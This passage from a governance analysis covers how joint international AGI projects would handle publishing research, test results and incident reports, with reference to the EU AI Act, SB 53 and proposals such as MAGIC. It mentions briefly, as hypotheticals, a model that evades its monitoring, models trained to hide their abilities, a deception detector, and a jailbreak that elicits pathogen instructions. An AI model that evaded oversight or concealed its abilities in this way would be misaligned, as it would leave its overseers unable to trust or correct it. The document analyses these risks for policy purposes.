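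The results are also dated. The models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's best, and what a test measures can change as models improve. ANLI, for example, consists of language questions that its designers chose because they fooled the leading models of the time. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%.

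Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which tests would overlap with capability, and that lesson probably does carry over. Similar arguments suggest that both ANLI and resistance to jailbreaks are separate from general ability, but only the jailbreak tests proved to be separate. This is a problem both for MAGIC's reviewers and for European managers who have to assign a programme to a tier before it has produced anything.

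### What rival states could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues approached the problem through cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. They asked whether working together in an area would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They rated four areas:

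| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

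Protocols, which include shared standards for reporting AI incidents, received the best rating because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The rating covers the standards and not the reports, so it doesn't show that an account of a particular break-in would be harmless.

Verification means checking claims about, for example, how much computing power a training run used. This needn't reveal how to train a better model, but inspectors who visited a data centre might learn about its chips and security. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, which a partner could use for other purposes, although software for running tests is less sensitive than a cluster of chips.

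The reasons for the evaluation ratings are the most useful for writing a publication rule. A test doesn't improve a model, but testers often use special techniques to get its best performance, and developers can borrow them. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks can also contain specialist knowledge. Tests for bias or false statements usually don't, so a project could share those much more freely.

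These ratings are expert judgements by Bucknall and colleagues about cooperation rather than publication. Publishing a finding carries less risk of sabotage because it gives no one access to shared computers, but it gives the finding to every rival, including those that offer nothing in return. The ratings also omit alignment techniques and interpretability, where the proposals disagree most.

There is at least one precedent for sharing a safety technique with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An alignment technique that changes how a developer trains the whole model is harder to separate from sensitive information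 about the model.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, also looks for "areas of mutual interest" among competitors. It suggests they could share some work on verification, risk-management standards and evaluations because this gives little competitive advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Bucknall and colleagues take a similar view, but Yoshua Bengio contributed to both papers, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

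### When a safety advance encourages more risk

A safety finding can contain no capability information and still lead to more powerful models. If a technique makes a model safer, its developer may decide that building a riskier one is now acceptable. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, some drivers may go faster when they wear a seat belt.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety–performance tradeoff model to study this question among competing developers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* defines performance as how capable a system the developer builds, and safety as how likely the system is to avoid a disaster. A curve shows the highest performance possible at each level of safety. A shared safety advance moves the curve, so the same performance becomes safer. Each developer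 then chooses a new point on the curve, knowing that its rivals have the technique too. The model also includes a performance boundary, beyond which any increase costs too much to be practical.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Two developers can each build a careful model or a fast one, and only the winner of the race deploys its model. A developer values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. Two models of the same kind are equally likely to win, but a fast model beats a careful one 70% of the time. At first, a careful model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster and a fast one has a 30% chance.

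If its rival is careful, a careful developer can expect 0.97 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.73, while a fast developer can expect 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.97 × 0.5, or about 0.64. Being careful is also slightly better against a fast rival, so both developers choose to be careful.

Then someone publishes a technique that cuts every model's risk by two-thirds. Against a careful rival, a developer now gets 0.74 from being careful and 0.78 from going fast. Going fast is also better against a fast rival, so both developers switch to going fast.

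| | Careful model's risk | Fast model's risk | Both developers build | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 3% | 30% | Careful models | 3% |
| After the advance | 1% | 10% | Fast models | 10% |
| After a much larger advance | 0.2% | 2% | Fast models | 2% |

The example exaggerates the danger, because real developers have more than two choices and could speed up a little at a time. Modeling Cooperation says that total risk rises in the full model only under restrictive assumptions about the advance and about how performance decides the winner, and considers this "highly unlikely" in practice. A more plausible worry is that developers will offset some or all of the safety gain by taking more risks. RLHF may have had a similar effect, since more reliable models are easier to release.

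Sharing still lowers total risk if the advance is large enough, as in the last row of the table, or if developers are already building the fastest models they can, because they have nothing riskier to switch to. If each developer in the example thought losing was as bad as a disaster, both would build fast models from the start, and the technique would cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 10%. Sharing a modest safety advance may therefore do more good among reckless developers than among fairly cautious ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, similarly concludes that risk compensation among states can weaken or reverse the benefit when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

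A law against the fast model would work too. In the example, it would leave both developers with careful models and a 1% chance of disaster, which both would prefer to racing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model in which firms may also support regulation, because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But limits on computing power don't always help in that model, since a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety.

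MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both come with an enforced limit on outsiders' training, so they could share alignment research with less fear of risk compensation, in which rivals respond to each safety advance by building something more powerful. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would be more exposed to this risk because its rivals would face no such limit.

### What test results reveal about the race

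Evaluation results can affect a race in another way, by showing rivals how far ahead the project is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without a disaster. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is

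e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. If the first state's performance is 0.1 higher, it has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. The last variable is enmity, which measures how much a state minds losing to its rival.

States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader that knows its capability is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. A leader that knows it is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races.

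Historical examples conflict on whether disclosure speeds up a race. The Soviet Union revealed a slight lead when it publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States sped up in response. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and didn't set off a race. But American officials who lacked good information about Soviet missiles in the 1950s overestimated them and built far more of their own than they needed to catch up.

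More recent work strengthens the case for disclosure but doesn't settle it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development over safe development. If governments behave the same way, a score that shows a rival it is losing might make it more reckless instead of persuading it to give up.

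A project could avoid part of this problem by separating results about behaviour and safeguards from results about ability. For example, it could report that a common type of monitor missed a model's misbehaviour, but leave out details that would help someone train a model to evade oversight. This would warn other developers without showing exactly how capable the model was. Publishing a high score on a test of cyberattacks would reveal more about the model's abilities, even if the project withheld the test questions.

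### Measuring what a finding gives away

On this evidence, a project could usually release its reporting standards, its methods for verifying claims and its results on behaviour and safeguards without doing much to spread capabilities. It could probably also release most incident reports after removing details that would help an attacker, though this judgement is based on what such reports contain and nobody seems to have tested it. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are much harder to separate from capability, as are training methods that make it more useful as well as safer. Specialist weapons tests are dangerous to release for a different reason, because the questions themselves may teach readers something about weapons.

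Much of alignment research and interpretability falls in between. For this work, an experiment would be more useful than another argument. The project could give an unpublished paper to one group of engineers but not to a similar group with the same computing power. Both groups would try to improve a model's performance, and then its safety. If the paper helped a great deal with safety but hardly at all with performance, the project would have a good reason to publish it. The engineers would have to work inside the project so that the trial didn't leak the paper.

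Such a trial would miss slower effects. Engineers working on transformers in 2022 might have gained nothing from the paper on induction heads, but a different team used it months later to improve another design. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by taking a random sample of older safety papers, tracing which capability advances drew on them, and asking independent experts whether those advances would have come just as soon without the papers.

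Neither study would detect risk compensation, which depends on what developers do after they get the technique. To detect it, someone would need to record how much risk developers accepted before and after a major safety advance, using the same tests each time. Developers would have to share results they now often keep private, including those for models they decided not to release.

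## Who would see evaluation results and incident reports

The members of a joint project might want to withhold a test result or an incident report even if it wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful model. A test result can reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards before the project has fixed them. An incident report can embarrass a member state. News of a theft from a data centre in Canada, for example, would suggest that Canadian security had failed. Research papers seldom cause either problem, and they can usually wait, whereas a warning about a stolen model is much less useful after a month.

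The right audience for a report depends on the report's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions of a reporting system, including its policy goal. It counts as an incident any event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment, which includes near misses. Near misses have no victims to complain, so outsiders may hear of them only if somebody has a duty to report them.

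Suppose testers find a short piece of text that makes the project's newest model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the project published everything, including the text, other developers could check their own models the same day, but anyone who wanted the pathogen could use the text too. A public summary might report only that the safeguards had failed a test and that engineers had repaired them. The public would learn something about the project's reliability, but the summary wouldn't help other developers find the same weakness. The project could also send the details in confidence to people who can act on them, such as other developers and the authorities that control dangerous biological materials. It could then publish a summary, and release the details once everyone had fixed the problem.

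### Audits by national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers could train large models only while AI safety institutes judged the risks acceptable. The institutes or other public bodies would run some of the tests themselves at intervals during training and could examine a model's inner workings, so they would see many results first-hand. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

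The treaty would ideally cover public and private models, whether civilian or military. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that several other proposals give an international research institute, so a joint AGI project would have to admit the auditors too.

If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the plan would require governments to make sure that development paused, but it sets no deadline for the institute to warn its counterparts abroad. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The British and American institutes have published reports on their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but they did so voluntarily.

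Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to be required to report harm caused by AI, and citizens to have a way to report it. They propose this as a preparatory step, not as a provision of the treaty. They think people may support strict rules only after seeing concrete harm, and that incident reports could raise awareness of the risks. This is a reason to publish at least a summary, since a confidential report to a regulator won't change many minds.

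A joint project would complicate the audits. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions, so they would have to accept one another's results. But a laboratory with sites in several countries has no obvious home institute. If the host country's institute did all the testing, the other members would depend on the government with the most to hide. If every member's institute ran its own tests, many more people would learn the project's secrets. A reasonable compromise would be for two institutes to do the testing, one of them from outside the host country.

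### Alarms inside a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, is about a project under the direct control of the United States government rather than a joint one, but it explains in detail how quickly bad news should be reported.

Technical teams would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed any of the dangerous abilities on a list. They would also report each time "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. Companies already use such triggers for their own tests. According to the paper, OpenAI's trigger is a doubling, Anthropic's is a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's is a sixfold increase.

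The reports would go to a board of technical experts, to chosen officials in the Executive Branch, and to two teams inside the project. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and that the safety methods worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of each kind of catastrophe before the project moved to its next stage. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this team separate from the people who manage the risks, because the managers' judgements about which risks are worth taking could distort the estimates.

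Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run. They might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk-monitoring teams, and news of a credible threat would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours.

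The public would learn much less. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it. The inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, with any material that might threaten national security removed. The public might therefore wait about eight months to read about an accident that the President heard about on the day it happened.

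Foreign governments would mostly hear nothing. But if the United States paused the project because of an imminent catastrophic risk, Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous abilities, in order to begin talks on a treaty. The plan includes no similar notice to allies.

A joint project could copy CRITIC, the emergency channel, but send messages to the members' leaders instead of the President. CRITIC was designed to reach all its recipients at the same time. Simultaneous delivery would matter more in a joint project, because the host government would otherwise hear first and could decide what to tell the others. More recipients would mean more leaks, but an emergency message would only need to cover what has happened and what each government should do.

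### What companies already have to report

Private developers already have legal duties to disclose some of this information. As the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on a related duty, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. These models normally include any trained with more than 10^25 operations.

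The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and other experts drafted. Companies don't have to follow the Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

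California's main relevant law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
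| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Confidential reports on tests and risks | A full report on each model, normally by the time of release | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months (large developers only) |
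| What the public sees | A summary of the model report, if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks | A summary of risk assessments when a model comes out (large developers only), and yearly anonymised information on incidents from 2027 |

The two laws can treat the same event differently. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights but nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the developer may not have to tell California. The European rule would suit a joint project better, because other governments need to know about a stolen model before somebody uses it.

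Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

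The AI Office also receives far more detail about tests than the public does. Under the Code's safety chapter, a model report includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, an explanation of how the testers got the model's best performance, and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers can remove information only if national security law requires it.

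The report must even cover some capability information, and the Code's examples include new designs that make training much more efficient and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. The AI Office must keep this information confidential. Companies that follow the Code therefore already give an outside regulator information that many of the joint proposals would guard most closely. This makes it harder for a joint project to argue that no outside body should see its test results, though it doesn't prove that the Office can keep the information safe.

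SB 53 lets developers remove information from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. A joint project could easily copy this rule, which would make it harder to hide a report merely because it embarrassed a member, since embarrassment isn't a permitted reason.

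California's system for reporting incidents would be harder to copy. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law because releasing them might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The public will get anonymised information that combines many incidents. Anonymising reports can work when several companies submit them, but if a joint project had a monopoly, everyone would know whose incidents they were. The project could instead publish a summary after a delay.

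### Would these laws bind a joint project?

Who would see evaluation results and incident reports depends partly on whether the project releases its models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A project that kept its models for its own scientists would probably not have to report anything to the AI Office, and the same is true of a company that did this.

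The Act's national security exemption covers only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A project that also offered its model to hospitals couldn't use this exemption for the hospital version.

SB 53 covers more of what a closed laboratory does, because a developer's duties begin when it starts training and include models that only its own staff use. But a joint project might not count as a large developer. It would have no revenue in the year before it opened, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether money from member governments counts as revenue. A smaller developer still has to report critical incidents, but the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

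If governments founded the project by treaty, as they did CERN, it would probably have legal immunities. A 2004 protocol among CERN's member states makes CERN's buildings and archives inviolable and protects it from most lawsuits. These immunities are meant to stop any single country from controlling a shared organisation through its courts or police. If an AGI project had the same immunities, the host country's regulator couldn't demand an incident report or search for one.

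The AI Act may still apply to an organisation that has immunity. Its definition of a provider includes public bodies, and it exempts international organisations only when they use AI in certain kinds of police and judicial cooperation. A treaty organisation that released a model in Europe would therefore seem to have the same duties as a company, but the Commission would find it much harder to enforce them. The Commission's best option might be to keep the model off the European market.

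American law gives international organisations less immunity by default. In a 2019 case against the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, the Supreme Court ruled that they have the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity usually doesn't cover commercial activity, so a project that sold access to its models could face lawsuits in the United States unless its founding treaty gave it more protection.

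The members could also agree to outside supervision from the start. For example, French and Swiss radiation regulators jointly oversee safety at CERN under a 2010 agreement between CERN and the two countries. An AGI project could give its host's safety institute a similar role without giving up its other immunities.

The EU can set up a body with other partners, called a Joint Undertaking, to run a research programme, as it did with EuroHPC, which buys and operates supercomputers. A European AGI laboratory in this form would be subject to the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents. Any EU citizen or resident could ask for a test result or incident report, and the laboratory would normally have to reply within 15 working days, a duty that no private company has.

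However, the laboratory would have to refuse a request if releasing the document would harm public security, defence or international relations. The exception for international relations might well cover a report that embarrassed a member state. The laboratory could also refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. It would still have to release any parts of the document that the exceptions didn't cover, and the applicant could challenge a refusal in court. This right of access is an advantage over a treaty organisation, but the process is slow and helps only people who know what to ask for.

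If the laboratory released a model, it would also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the Office is part of the Commission, which would probably help run the laboratory, as it does with EuroHPC. The regulator would then be partly responsible for the accidents it was investigating.

The company that the Intelsat for AGI project hired to build its model would still be subject to national law. An American contractor would generally have to comply with California's SB 53 if it did business in the state, even though the project owned the results. In Europe, the legal duties would fall on whoever put the model on the market under its own name, which might be the project rather than the contractor.

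Two exceptions in SB 53 could limit what a joint project's contractor must report. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the US government signed the contract and included a secrecy clause, the contractor might not have to report to California. If the joint project signed it as a separate international organisation, the first exception probably wouldn't apply. Allies who want the reports to continue therefore have reason to care who signs the contract. Congress could also override the state law altogether.

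### Which designs would disclose less than a company?

The table compares a private developer with four of the proposals. The entries for the proposals are inferences from their general rules and probable legal form.

| | Incidents: duty to tell an outside authority | Tests: duty to inform the public |
|---|---|---|
| Large private developer that releases models in California and the EU | Yes | Yes, in summary |
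| MAGIC | Probably none | None |
| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Yes, once it releases a large model in the EU | Yes, including before release |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes for an American contractor, unless a federal contract or law prevents it | Yes, in summary, if the contractor releases the model in California |
| Open Global Investment | The same as a private developer | The same as a private developer |

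MAGIC would disclose the least. It would be a treaty organisation that kept its most powerful models to itself, so the AI Act would probably not apply, and its immunities would make SB 53 hard to enforce even if it were in California. Its staff would also have fewer rights. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, but a MAGIC scientist might go to prison for doing so.

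The MAGIC proposal doesn't list the events that the laboratory must report to its member governments or set a deadline for reporting them, whereas a company that follows the Code must report listed events to the AI Office by set deadlines. Supporters of MAGIC could answer that the member governments would own the laboratory and could ask for its reports. That may be enough for the most powerful members.

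The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would tell the public more than companies have to, by publishing safety assessments and disclosing information about models still in training. But neither version of the plan requires the laboratory to report its own accidents. European law would require some incident reporting once the laboratory released a large model, but a theft of model weights during training, when they might be most valuable, could still go unreported.

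Intelsat for AGI could disclose about as much as a company or considerably less, depending on the contract. The allies might even know less than the regulators. If a contractor's model evaded its monitoring and became much more dangerous as a result, California's Office of Emergency Services would have a right to be told within 15 days, but Forethought's draft treaty gives allies such as Japan and Canada no such right.

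The founders of any of these projects could prevent this with one clause in the treaty. The clause would require the project to disclose at least as much as any member's law requires of a private developer, whether or not the project released its models. It would also name an outside body to receive the confidential reports. If an EU country joined, the project would then have to report a theft of its weights within about five days, even if it never sold anything in Europe.

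## Who decides when publication is disputed

Few of the proposals name a person or body to decide when a joint project's alignment team wants to release a paper and its head of security wants to hold it back. A regulator that receives the project's confidential reports may have no power to publish them, and it would have little say over research papers.

In the table, "explicit" means the text contains the rule, and "implied" means the rule follows from more general provisions. "Silent" means the text has no rule and offers too little to infer one. The last row covers a treaty that would restrict AI research without running a laboratory.

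| Design | Alignment research | Evaluation results | Incident reports | What stays closed | Deciding body | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Convention, applied to AI | Explicit: publish | Implied: publish | Silent | Explicit: only security information that members hold | Implied: the Council | Explicit: International Court of Justice, for states |
| AI Safety Project | Explicit: publish | Implied: publish at least the methods | Silent | Explicit: other valuable innovations | Implied: internal reviewers | Silent |
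| CERN for AI | Implied: mostly open | Explicit: public safety assessments | Explicit for companies' accidents, which go to the authorities | Explicit: upper-tier models and dual-use work | Implied: the Executive Director | Implied: EU courts, after a request for documents |
| MAGIC | Explicit: closed until vetted | Implied: closed until vetted | Implied: closed until vetted | Explicit: all unvetted research | Silent | Silent |
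| Intelsat for AGI | Implied: the project's property | Silent | Silent | Explicit: model weights, unless two-thirds vote to release them | Implied: weighted vote | Silent |
| The bridge powers' Blueprint | Explicit but optional: shared among members | Implied: shared among members | Silent | Implied: trade secrets | Implied: appointed managers | Silent |
| Draft agreement to prevent superintelligence | Implied: free unless it counts as banned research | Implied: free | Explicit: protection for people who report violations | Explicit: banned research | Explicit: Research Controls division, subject to vetoes | Explicit: requests to move the boundary |

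Only the draft agreement explicitly names a body to rule on research. Incident reports get the least attention, and none of the joint projects has an explicit rule for reporting its own accidents.

CERN has the clearest appeal process. Under Article XI of its Convention, member states can take a dispute about the Convention's meaning to the International Court of Justice if the Council can't settle it. A government could therefore argue there that CERN had broken its promise to publish, but a scientist could not.

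### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of its researchers propose a halt that might last for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model within that limit.

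Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose models, if they would significantly increase what the models can do or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or to get round the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

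A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "Controlled" research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. "Banned" research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, teach or publish it. The ban on publishing covers only the second class, so scientists could presumably publish Controlled research unless the division reclassified it first.

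The division could redraw both boundaries as conditions changed, or when a scientist, an organisation or a member state asked it to. In an emergency, the Director-General of the coalition's technical body could move the boundary of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This power is much better suited to imposing secrecy than lifting it, because nobody could recall a paper published during the 30 days.

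At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. MIRI's researchers argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve changes. This is true when the two countries agree, but if they disagree, the existing rule stays in force even if it is outdated.

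Article VIII has no general exemption for alignment research. Most of it would presumably be legal, but a technique like RLHF, which made models both safer and more useful, might be restricted as a better way to train general-purpose models. This could be a serious problem for the plan, because one condition that MIRI's researchers suggest for ending the halt is that the alignment field has a record of solving its problems over several years. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, but accept that these may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", the field alignment researchers work in.

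An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would let member states make voluntary contributions to research on alignment and interpretability. The council could also exempt activities such as safety evaluations from the limits on training by a two-thirds vote, but these exemptions don't settle what scientists may publish.

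A scientist who disagreed with a ruling could ask the Research Controls division to explain the boundary or move it. Article VIII sets no deadline for a reply, doesn't require the division to give reasons, and provides no appeal if it refuses. A government could argue its case through its representative in the division, but only the United States and China would have a veto.

Governments would also have a separate process for disputes. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the complaining state can go to the council. These steps suit a complaint that another state is hiding a data centre, but they would be awkward for a government that thinks the treaty's own officials have banned a useful safety technique.

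### A deception detector that makes training cheaper

Suppose a joint project's alignment team learns to detect deceptive behaviour by watching a model's internal activity during training. That activity also shows which training examples are useless, and leaving them out cuts the cost of training by 30%. Anyone who understands the detector can work out how to make the same saving, so the project can't publish the detector without also revealing how to train models for less.

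*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the most expensive training run of 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion, so a 30% saving would be worth about $2 billion. But it would not change the race much. A given amount of computation achieves about three times as much each year, so the saving equals about four months of ordinary progress. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer was worth about two years. The detector seems worth those four months if it works well on other developers' models. The project's managers might disagree, and whether their opinion matters depends on the project's design.

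Under a CERN-type rule, nobody would have to decide whether to publish, because CERN's Convention has no exception for valuable or dangerous results. But it also has no deadline, so a nervous director could keep delaying a paper by asking for more experiments.

Under the CERN for AI proposal, the Executive Director would probably decide, whichever tier the team worked in. Besides publishing or withholding the detector, the director could license it, since Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory to license some of its breakthroughs to partner companies. Licensing would be tempting because it would bring in money, but it would keep the detector from most of the developers who need it.

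The independent experts on the Scaling and Deployment Board might try to take the paper to the member governments, but it is unclear whether their right to propose "dissemination" covers research as well as models. One passage of the blueprint calls this board "Scaling and Dissemination", which slightly strengthens their case.

MAGIC's unnamed reviewers would probably refuse publication, since the detector closely resembles the smaller-black-box method that Hausenloy and colleagues use to justify reviewing everything. But they also suggest in a footnote that in some versions of the plan MAGIC could lend computing power to outsiders, and that safety researchers outside MAGIC would work on interpretability and value alignment. The vetting rule applies only to research "undertaken at MAGIC", so nothing in the proposal would stop an outside researcher who discovered the detector from posting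 it online the same day. The danger would be the same, so the rule should depend on the finding, not on where the researcher works.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States could probably publish or withhold the method with its own votes. Forethought's draft treaty provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, but not for one to decide disputes over research. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, which would give the allies some leverage, but they are unlikely to shut down the whole project over a research paper.

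The Blueprint has no rule on telling anyone outside the partnership about the method, though members might learn of it through the regular sharing of research findings. The partnership's appointed managers would probably decide whether to publish, because the Blueprint is meant to allow rapid decisions and avoid the lengthy consensus processes that have slowed other international projects. A partnership trying to catch up with richer American companies would find it hard to give away a method that saves $2 billion.

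The draft agreement would make a joint AGI project illegal, so suppose instead that a laboratory makes the discovery while training small models. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether a 30% saving is "dramatic", which it isn't compared with the usual pace of progress. The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It omits that qualifier and restricts any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods, so it would clearly cover the detector. The qualifier could therefore determine whether scientists need permission to publish the work.

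If the division classed the method as Banned, the laboratory would have to stop using the detector and keep it secret. The United States or China could veto the ruling, but the agreement doesn't specify what happens after a veto. When the two countries disagree about changing an old boundary, the old boundary stays. That rule doesn't settle the status of a new method, which has no earlier classification.

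A joint project could borrow one idea from the agreement, which would limit developers to an approved list of training techniques above 10^22 operations. Even if the division let scientists publish the detector, nobody could legally use it in a training run above that threshold until the technical body had added it to the list. A project with an enforced limit on outside training could likewise publish a safety method and restrict the use of its capability benefits. This wouldn't stop a secret project, but it would make publication considerably less risky among developers who obey the law.

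### Four kinds of deciding body

These designs would leave the decision to the project's leadership, its member states, independent experts or an outside regulator, and some would involve more than one of them. The ratings below are rough judgements, because none of these bodies has ruled on a joint AGI project's research.

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Exposure to one dominant state |
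|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project leadership | Hours or days | High | Severe | Depends on who appoints the director |
| Vote of member states | Days to months | Low without advisers | Moderate | Severe if votes follow money |
| Independent experts | Days or weeks | High, if they can see the work | Low to moderate | Low, if members choose them jointly |
| Outside regulator | Weeks, unless the law sets a deadline | Mixed | Low, if it has no part in the project | Severe if it belongs to the host state |

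The strongest argument for letting a project's leaders decide is that they can issue urgent warnings quickly. If the project discovers that a widely used training method teaches models to hide their abilities, its staff will understand the danger before anyone else and could alert other developers the same day, while a committee would first need someone to explain the problem.

Petropoulos and colleagues argue more generally that managers should run the laboratory. They point to political interference at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council, and prefer the European Space Agency's arrangement, in which governments set the strategy and a Director General runs operations. Leaving operations to managers makes sense for hiring and buying chips, but less sense when the disputed paper describes the managers' own mistakes.

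Member governments have the best claim to make irreversible decisions. If a published method helps a hostile state, their citizens will bear the consequences, and voters can remove a government more easily than a laboratory director. Petropoulos and colleagues also argue that AI is becoming so political that a neutral-looking board would only invite "backdoor influence", and that it is better for governments to exercise power openly.

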